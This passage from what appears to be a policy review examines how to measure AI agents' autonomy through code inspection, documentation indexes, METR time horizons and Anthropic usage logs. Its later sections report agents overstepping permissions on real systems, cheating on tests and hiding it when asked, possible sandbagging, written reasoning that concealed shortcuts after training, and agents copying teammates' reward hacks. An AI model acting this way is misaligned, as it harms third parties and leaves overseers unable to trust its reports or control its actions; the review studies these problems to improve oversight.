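Cihon and colleagues proposed using AI to grade every open-source AutoGen application. Nobody appears to have published such a survey, but two studies in 2026 automated parts of the work.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that maps which agents an application contains, which tools they can call and where approval is required. In the paper's example, a research agent can only search the web, but it can hand its work to another agent that sends email. The email tool requires approval every time. An inspector who read only the research agent's list of tools would miss that its work can lead to an email. The map shows both that route and the approval step.

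Wang and colleagues ran the program on 5,399 projects, taking a median of 14 seconds each. It doesn't grade autonomy, and it doesn't cover AutoGen or finished products such as Claude Code. Its main security test checks for places where text in a prompt could influence a powerful tool, such as one that runs commands. When they checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but had received no warning from the program, they found nine risks it had missed. Custom wrappers around tools caused several of these misses, and custom tools had also complicated the human raters' work.

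In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search 6,549 projects, including some built with AutoGen, for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Manual review confirmed 68 failures. In one, when the model behind an NVIDIA customer-service assistant returns an empty answer, the assistant adds a request for "a real output" and tries again, with no cap on the number of attempts.

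These results show how searching for a setting can mislead. An inspector who finds a limit on one agent's turns could wrongly grade the application as bounded, because a larger loop may keep restarting that agent. An inspector could also miss a limit that exists. One of the program's six false alarms concerned an application that had no visible limit in the loop but inherited a default of three rounds. The AutoGen scheme gives the highest grade when a limit is missing, so an inspector using it could grade this application too high.

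General-purpose AI did worse than the specialised program in this study. A coding agent built on GPT-5.5 found 50 of the 68 failures, and the same model reading files one at a time found 23. The comparison favours the specialised program, because Hou and colleagues tested the methods only on projects where that program had already found suspicious loops, and gave each method three minutes per project. Newer models with more time would probably do better.

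Some permissions are set in written instructions rather than in the program's code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that one in four popular, active GitHub projects has a top-level file of instructions for coding agents, with expectations about code, testing and collaboration. A project could use such a file to tell agents to ask before deleting anything. An approval step in the code makes the agent wait, but a written instruction works only if the model follows it, and the study doesn't establish how often models do.

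### What developers publish

Most commercial agents are closed source, so outsiders have to rely on documentation. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. The index covers fewer agents than the previous edition, but in greater depth. They used documents, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but ran no experiments and analysed no code, even for the seven agents whose developers publish the software around the model.

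To enter the Index, an agent had to pass four tests of agency:

- For autonomy, it had to work with little oversight and make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user.
- For goal complexity, it had to reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions.
- For environmental interaction, it needed permission to change things on a computer and the ability to choose its tools.
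- For generality, it had to handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

An agent also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. It needed a sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty of the 95 candidates qualified. The results therefore describe prominent general-purpose products and may not hold for a hospital's scheduling agent or a company's internal tools.

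Staufer and colleagues rated the agents on Feng and colleagues' five levels. Chat assistants were typically at levels 1 to 3, since they act and then wait for the next message. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5 and offered few chances to intervene during a task. Enterprise agents were at levels 1 and 2 while people were designing them, but often at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, when an incoming email or a change in a database could trigger them.

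These ranges are loose. The Index counts Claude Code as a chat product but puts it at levels 1 to 4. In planning mode it behaves much like a chatbot, and with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking. ChatGPT Agent, also in the chat category, is at levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at levels 1 to 3 during design and level 5 when they run on automatic triggers.

When customers build their own agents on a platform, Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This is a sensible way to find the most autonomy a product permits, but it is little help in judging a particular deployment. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, and a business that keeps this default has a much less autonomous agent than a business that removes it. A rule based on the product's highest level would treat both businesses the same.

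The documentation was better on controls than on safety. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four autonomous agents had no documented way: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some enterprise platforms let customers stop all agents at once but not individual ones. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch even at level 5, so a deployed Breeze agent without one would not meet the minimum for the level the Index gives it. HubSpot may have a stop control that its public documents don't mention.

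The Index has eight safety entries per agent, including guardrails, testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Claude Code had information in all eight entries, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it in only one. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

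Staufer and colleagues record "none found" when they found no public information about something, and "none" when they confirmed that it doesn't exist. A regulator who treated the two alike would penalise companies for poor documentation and poor safety in the same way, although the remedies differ.

The Index is less informative about reliability than the AutoGen study. One annotator filled in each entry and at least one other reviewed it, and they disagreed on 37 of 1,350 entries. That rate is low, but people are more likely to agree with an answer they are reviewing than to reach the same answer independently. The figure also covers facts such as price and release date, not just autonomy levels. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

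The Index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and many have surely changed since. This seems to be the latest edition, and the AI Agent Index website still presented it as current in June 2026. The Index alone can't establish the website's claim that autonomy levels are rising, because the previous edition had different entry criteria and came out before Feng and colleagues published their levels.

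### Is "intermediate autonomy" level 2?

The Index's autonomy test requires "at least intermediate autonomy", a term from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues say this corresponds to Feng and colleagues' level 2, but going by the definitions, the two don't appear to match.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system with intermediate autonomy does most tasks itself but relies on its principal for critical decisions. This closely resembles Feng and colleagues' level 3, where the agent does most of the work and consults its user. Their level 2, where the user shares the work and can take over, is closer to partial autonomy, which is one step below intermediate on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

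The match isn't exact in either case, since one scale partly counts tasks and the other describes the user's role. An agent could fit both intermediate autonomy and level 2 if it did most of the work in a collaboration that its user was free to take over. Kevin Feng, who devised the five levels with two colleagues, also co-wrote the Index, so equating the two is unlikely to be the result of a careless reading of level 2. Still, level 3 is the more natural match for intermediate autonomy.

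The discrepancy probably had little effect on which agents entered the Index, because most of the ranges it reports extend to level 3 or above. It would matter more in a law. A duty that began at level 2 would cover OpenAI's Operator, which Feng and colleagues put at level 2, but a duty that began at "intermediate autonomy" might not. Lawmakers who take a threshold from one scale can't safely assume that a published conversion to another scale will keep the threshold in the same place.

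### What each method can establish

Code is better evidence than documentation that a limit on an agent's permissions is enforced. If the program makes an agent wait for approval before sending email, the agent cannot send email alone unless it has another way to send it. Ruling that out requires a complete list of the agent's tools, and human raters agreed less on this list than on any other part of the inspection.

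Documentation can show which modes and controls a developer offers, even for products whose code outsiders can't see, but it covers only what the developer chooses to disclose. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a standard inventory for each agent that would list its autonomy level, approval steps and tools, graded by risk. This would make gaps easier to spot, and a regulator with access to the agent's code could check the entries against it. Nobody has yet tested how well evidence from code and documentation agrees, and none of the ten AutoGen applications is among the Index's 30 agents.

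Neither the code nor the documentation shows how an agent is used after installation. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. For example, two companies could install the same coding agent, but at one a programmer reads every proposed change before approving it, while at the other the staff have turned on automatic approval and nobody reviews the changes first.

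## Testing agents and reading their usage logs

Those two companies would look the same in a test because they run the same agent. Their difference appears only in their usage logs, which record how often people approve the agent's actions, correct it or stop it. A test in which someone sets an agent a task and leaves it alone measures capability, while logs measure how much autonomy the agent exercises in use.

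### How METR derives a time horizon

The best-known test result for agents is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

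To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

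Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task without human help, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

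Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives ½. A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1 should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes, so a deployer who needs reliable work should look at a much shorter figure than the 50% horizon.

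A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR says that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. An agent with a one-hour horizon could therefore run unattended for weeks on short jobs, while a model with a far longer horizon could be part of a product that requires permission at every step.

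### The November 2026 figures

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a law set a threshold at the horizon of today's best model, the best model a year later would have a horizon about ten times as long.

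METR needed new tasks because models had become too capable for the old ones to measure well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. That month METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses. A regulator with a ten-hour threshold could not have told whether the model exceeded it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

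METR also tested models on work that takes judgement, which a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure covers only work with checkable answers, most of it in software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

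In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported ten hours could really be about four hours or 23. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

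Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the shape of the curve. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human working time is a ratio scale, but equal ratios of time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty.

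The doubling time is therefore a firmer finding than any single horizon, but a rule that sorts models by level needs the horizons.

### Adding help until the agent passes

METR's tests have no user, so they can't show whether an agent that fails alone would succeed with a little help. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because some AI companies' safety frameworks treat a model as riskier once it can do certain things by itself, such as earn money. These frameworks would rate an agent that needs only a user's click of approval to do this as safer than one that can do it alone, although the risks are similar.

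Their alternative is an assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by and the tester increases the help round by round:

1. The tester chooses a pass mark, *T*, and runs the agent on the tasks with no user involvement. An agent that reaches *T* is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user joins in as a level 4 user would, approving or rejecting what the agent proposes.
3. If it still falls short, the user adds the feedback and direction typical of level 3, and so on down the levels until the agent passes.
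4. The user keeps a log or diary of the help given, and the tester assigns a level from the record of the round in which the agent passed.

The user can be a person or another AI system. Showing that an agent is at level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

An agent's autonomy level depends heavily on the pass mark, *T*. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with both approvals and advice. It is at level 5 if *T* is 70%, level 4 if *T* is 80% and level 3 if *T* is 90%. A regulator who raised the pass mark to be stricter about quality would lower the agent's autonomy level, and perhaps reduce its developer's duties.

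There is also a tension between the test and the theory behind it. Feng and colleagues hold that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, yet an agent that passes alone gets the top level however its developer meant it to work. Imagine three agents that book hotels:

- One sends its user three options and books the first if no reply comes within an hour. With no user present it waits, books a suitable room and passes, so it is at level 5, even though in normal use its user chooses the hotel.
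- Another can't pay until someone approves. It stalls in the first round and passes once a user can click "approve", which puts it at level 4.
- The last never consults anyone and often books the wrong city. It fails alone, and because it has no way to take advice, it may fail every later round too. By design it is the most autonomous of the three, but it might never receive a level.

The test thus detects consultation that the software enforces but misses consultation that the agent can do without. Feng and colleagues refer both to measuring the involvement an agent requests, which depends largely on design, and to finding the minimum involvement it needs, which depends largely on capability. A tester could measure these separately by running the agent once with a user available from the start, to count its requests, and once with no user. Feng and colleagues only sketch the test and report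 no trial of it.

A test also has to resemble the work the agent will do. Rystrøm and colleagues analysed 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all their criteria for use in government, which include realistic tasks, relevance to the public sector, and reporting on cost and fairness. They say the size of the gap between benchmarks and deployment is unknown. Usage logs are one way to measure it.

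### How long Claude works before it stops

The most detailed public study of such logs is the one Anthropic published in February 2026. It uses data from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which customers connect their own software to Claude. The API data covers thousands of different deployments, but Anthropic sees only separate tool calls and can't reliably link them into sessions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

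Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has changed much less than the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company infers that the increase came from users trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work, as well as from better models. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

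The comparison with METR's figures supports that conclusion less than it appears to. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours of human working time, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn took about 42 minutes of elapsed time. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not draw inferences across the two measures, although it says in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude than they can handle.

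Turn length is a weak proxy for autonomy for several other reasons. A more capable model may finish the same job sooner. An agent can also divide its work among subagents, copies that run at the same time, so four of them working for ten minutes each would produce a ten-minute turn containing forty minutes of work. A slow computer lengthens a turn without adding any work. Turn length can also change because the users or their tasks change, even if what the agent can do and is free to do stays the same. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined office work.

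### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, but they can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This shift is usually described as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Oversight would appear to fall on a scale that counted only approvals and to grow on one that counted only interruptions.

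Other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the shift may come from people changing a default they dislike. The comparison also covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

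Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. But in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users had received enough help to carry on alone. When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. The logs also can't show whether users read an action before approving it.

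### A million actions scored for autonomy and risk

Anthropic's ratings of autonomy and risk come from the API data. Claude scored 998,481 tool calls, and Anthropic averaged the scores of similar calls. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a score of 10 means it could do substantial harm.

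| Type of action | Mean autonomy | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a system's health automatically | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fires and giving safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
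| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Apart from the backdoors, the more autonomous actions in the table tend to be less risky. This doesn't establish a general rule, because Anthropic published these groups as examples of especially high risk or especially high autonomy, and picking extremes can create such a pattern. The groups do show that actions can be high in risk or autonomy without being high in both. The backdoors are high in both, but Anthropic believes that many such actions were security tests. It also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

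Across the whole sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For instance, when an agent moderates a forum post, the text contains a person's words even though nobody is supervising the agent. Anthropic may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

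Human involvement also fell as the work became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that when a task has many steps, approving each one becomes impractical, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. This is awkward for proportionate oversight because humans may be least involved in the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

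The sample counts actions instead of deployments, so a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times, while an agent that settles an insurance claim in two steps counts twice. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls, and its work is unusually easy to test and undo. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group of actions that comes from too few customers, so a single company running a dangerous agent would not appear in the results. The scores have no fixed criteria for each level, and the company's staff could not read the underlying conversations to check them. A regulator could use data like these to decide which industries to look at first, but not to assign a level to a particular deployer.

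### Counting decisions instead of minutes

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), avoids some of the problems with turn length. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

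A faster computer wouldn't change these shares. They also correspond more closely to what most autonomy ladders are meant to measure, which is who decides. But a plain share counts all decisions equally, so naming a variable could count as much as deciding to delete a database.

The study also counted the actions Claude took after each prompt, which averaged about ten and sometimes exceeded 100. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of execution. Users whom the model rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with about five for novices. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Greater exercised autonomy therefore doesn't have to mean weaker supervision, since the users who gave the agent the most autonomy were also the best able to judge its work.

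The study's largest gap is that it covers only interactive sessions, in which a person and Claude exchange messages. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and regulators would most want to know about agents that run with nobody present.

### Where tests and use disagree

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) includes figures on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. It announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the same data, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one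 human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI had not shown that more hours of agent running time produced correspondingly more research, which is a further reason for caution about using running time as a measure.

In November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A single average for "research" would hide that difference from anyone deciding which tasks a person needs to monitor.

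Two to four hours at close to 50% success is roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, and the gap seems to be larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes.

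The data in Naam's comparison support the claim that horizons from tests are a poor guide to how long a task people can hand over at work, but not Naam's broader conclusion that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. The long horizons in the comparison are estimates converted from scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's units, not METR's own measurements. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear success criteria, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work or be impossible. METR times people who are new to the material, so a job that takes an in-house researcher three hours might count as considerably longer on METR's scale.

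Intervention counts are also ambiguous evidence. A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck or because they have thought of a better idea. Both count as interventions, but only the first shows a limit on what the agent could have done alone. To distinguish them, a regulator would need logs that include the reason for each intervention, which Anthropic's list of reasons for interruptions begins to provide.

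## Where observed behaviour misleads about agency

A log shows only what an agent did on particular occasions, so an inspector assigning an autonomy level has to infer what the agent would do on others. That inference can go wrong in several ways. Better tests and fuller records would fix most of these problems, but two would remain: even a correct autonomy score is weak evidence of whether an agent behaves well, and companies can design their products to get whatever score the law rewards.

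### When a script and a planner leave the same log

Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 500 requests, and each time the log shows it looking up the order, checking the returns policy and paying. A three-line script could have produced this log, and so could a language model that worked out the steps afresh for every customer. An inspector can learn almost nothing from 500 identical entries about which of the two produced them. A long and varied log would make a script less plausible, because the script would have to be very long too.

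The difference between a script and a planner matters when something breaks. If the order database goes down, the script stops with an error, while the planner might find the order number in the customer's email or log in with another employee's password. To find out which kind of system a product is, an inspector has to change the conditions, for instance by switching off the database in a sealed copy of the product. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test takes this approach.

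Accidents sometimes help show whether a system is doing more than following a fixed script. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security exercise in which a research model couldn't reach the fictional target it was meant to attack. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. A script written for the exercise would have failed. During part of the run, the model also recognised that it had entered a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

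Such behaviour shows that a system plans, but not whose goal it is pursuing. Axios interprets the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI as models concentrating on their assigned evaluations, with no sign of independent goals. The company that suffered the break-in would see much the same log whether the goal was assigned or the model's own. Cancelling the assignment halfway through could separate the two explanations, because an agent that was only trying to finish the exercise should then stop.

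### Approval without review

Most autonomy scales give an agent a lower score if a person must approve its actions, even if that person approves everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues fear that users at level 4 will do this.

Automation bias, which psychologists have long studied, is a reason to expect this. It is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when the other instruments showed it was wrong.

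Approval fatigue occurs when people stop reading an agent's requests because the requests keep coming and nearly all of them are harmless. It may be one reason experienced Claude Code users switch on full auto-approval more often, but turning it on leaves a record. If someone instead clicks "approve" 200 times without reading, the log looks like careful supervision, and a scale that counts approvals would give their agent a lower autonomy score than one running on auto-approval.

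The approval rate can't show whether a human reviewer is looking at the requests. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Over 50 requests, there is a 61% chance that none is bad and both reviewers approve them all.

A better test would be to plant errors. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, using software that adds images of fake weapons to the X-ray display. An inspector could add 20 bad requests to an approval queue, in a copy of the system where approving them does no harm. If the reviewer rejects four, the approval step catches about a fifth of the mistakes. The true figure may be lower, since planted errors are probably more obvious than real ones. But the test would directly measure whether the reviewer makes a difference, which an inspector can't tell from the presence of an approval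 button.

### Scores that depend on the test

A low test score can understate what an agent could do in use. The agent may have had poor tools. In Hou and colleagues' study, the model found far fewer endless loops when it read single files than when it worked as a coding agent. The agent may also have made too little effort, as Everitt and colleagues observed when models measured the blocks in their task too few times.

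A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, perhaps by doing worse on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats this separately from elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. The separation makes sense because better tools and more attempts can fix weak elicitation but won't help much if the model is deliberately underperforming.

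A regulator should therefore read a test score as a minimum for capability only if the agent earned it without cheating, and agents often cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. The usual score overstated their capability by more than half on average, and by as much as five times for some models.

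Models can also mistake real conditions for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. Although the logs record harm to real systems, they show how Claude acts when told it is in a simulation and do not directly measure how it acts when it knows the stakes are real.

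Evaluators can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use and investigate any large gap, though the gap might come from differences in the tasks. Making tests resemble real work reduces both the gap and the uncertainty about its cause.

### When stated reasoning and conduct part

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Training can change this text without changing the model's behaviour in the same way, so the text can mislead an inspector who uses it to judge what goal an agent was pursuing, or whether the agent or the user made a decision.

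Google found an example in one of its own training runs, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut here is a trick that satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task properly. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

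Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first set and 80 of the second. An inspector who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a fall of 10%, and one who counted the vocabulary would report a fall of 61%, although the number of shortcuts had risen by 26%.

This was a small run that fed into no production model, and the signs of shortcuts are themselves a proxy. But Google also found that the mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop.

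Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards can also mislead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Checking conduct directly is safer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into computer tasks, so that a program can check whether the agent took one without relying on the agent's explanation or on a human or AI judge. This works for shortcuts planted in a test, but a regulator assessing a product in use may still have to read the model's reasoning. The regulator should then find out whether the developer trained the model on how its reasoning looked, since such training could make the reasoning misleading. Google avoids penalising models' reasoning for this reason.

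### Actions beyond permission

Inspectors can read an agent's settings to learn what it has permission to do, but they can't safely treat those permissions as an upper limit on what it will do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in ways nobody intended. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its own web-reading tool. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

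Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company does not give a rate or the number of incidents or records reviewed. The cases prove that an agent can exceed its permissions, but not that it often does.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of a security exercise. The UK AI Security Institute ran the exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. An inspector who read one log at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If we treat the runs as independent, five logs would all have looked clean about 31% of the time, and the inspector would need to read 13 to have a 95% chance of catching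 at least one overreach. If the agent overreached once in a thousand runs, the inspector would need about 3,000 logs for the same chance.

Developers hold enough records to look for rarer events, but their searches can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter picked out. This turned up nothing else as serious. Few regulators could do this themselves, and they may not be comfortable with a company's model reading that company's logs.

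Users report similar behaviour outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. It classifies 6.6% of them as unauthorised access and 43.4% as overeagerness, and rates 3.4% as severe. A language model sorted the complaints, and nobody has verified them. They also can't be used to calculate how often such behaviour occurs, because there is no count of uneventful sessions. Still, they make it less likely that overreach happens only in tests.

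An inspector has to test whether a product's settings hold, even when they are strict. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Several modest agents

Grading agents one at a time can miss how independently they act as a group. In a company with three agents, one might prepare payments, another check and approve them, and a third send the money. Each looks fairly dependent because it waits for instructions or approval, yet no person ever sees a payment. Feng and colleagues' definitions allow this, because the "user" who approves an agent's action can be another AI system. An inspector could correct for this by following each chain of approvals until it reaches a human, and grading the group by how much the agents do before that point.

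Agents in groups can also behave in ways they rarely do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with automatic checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that seldom cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected.

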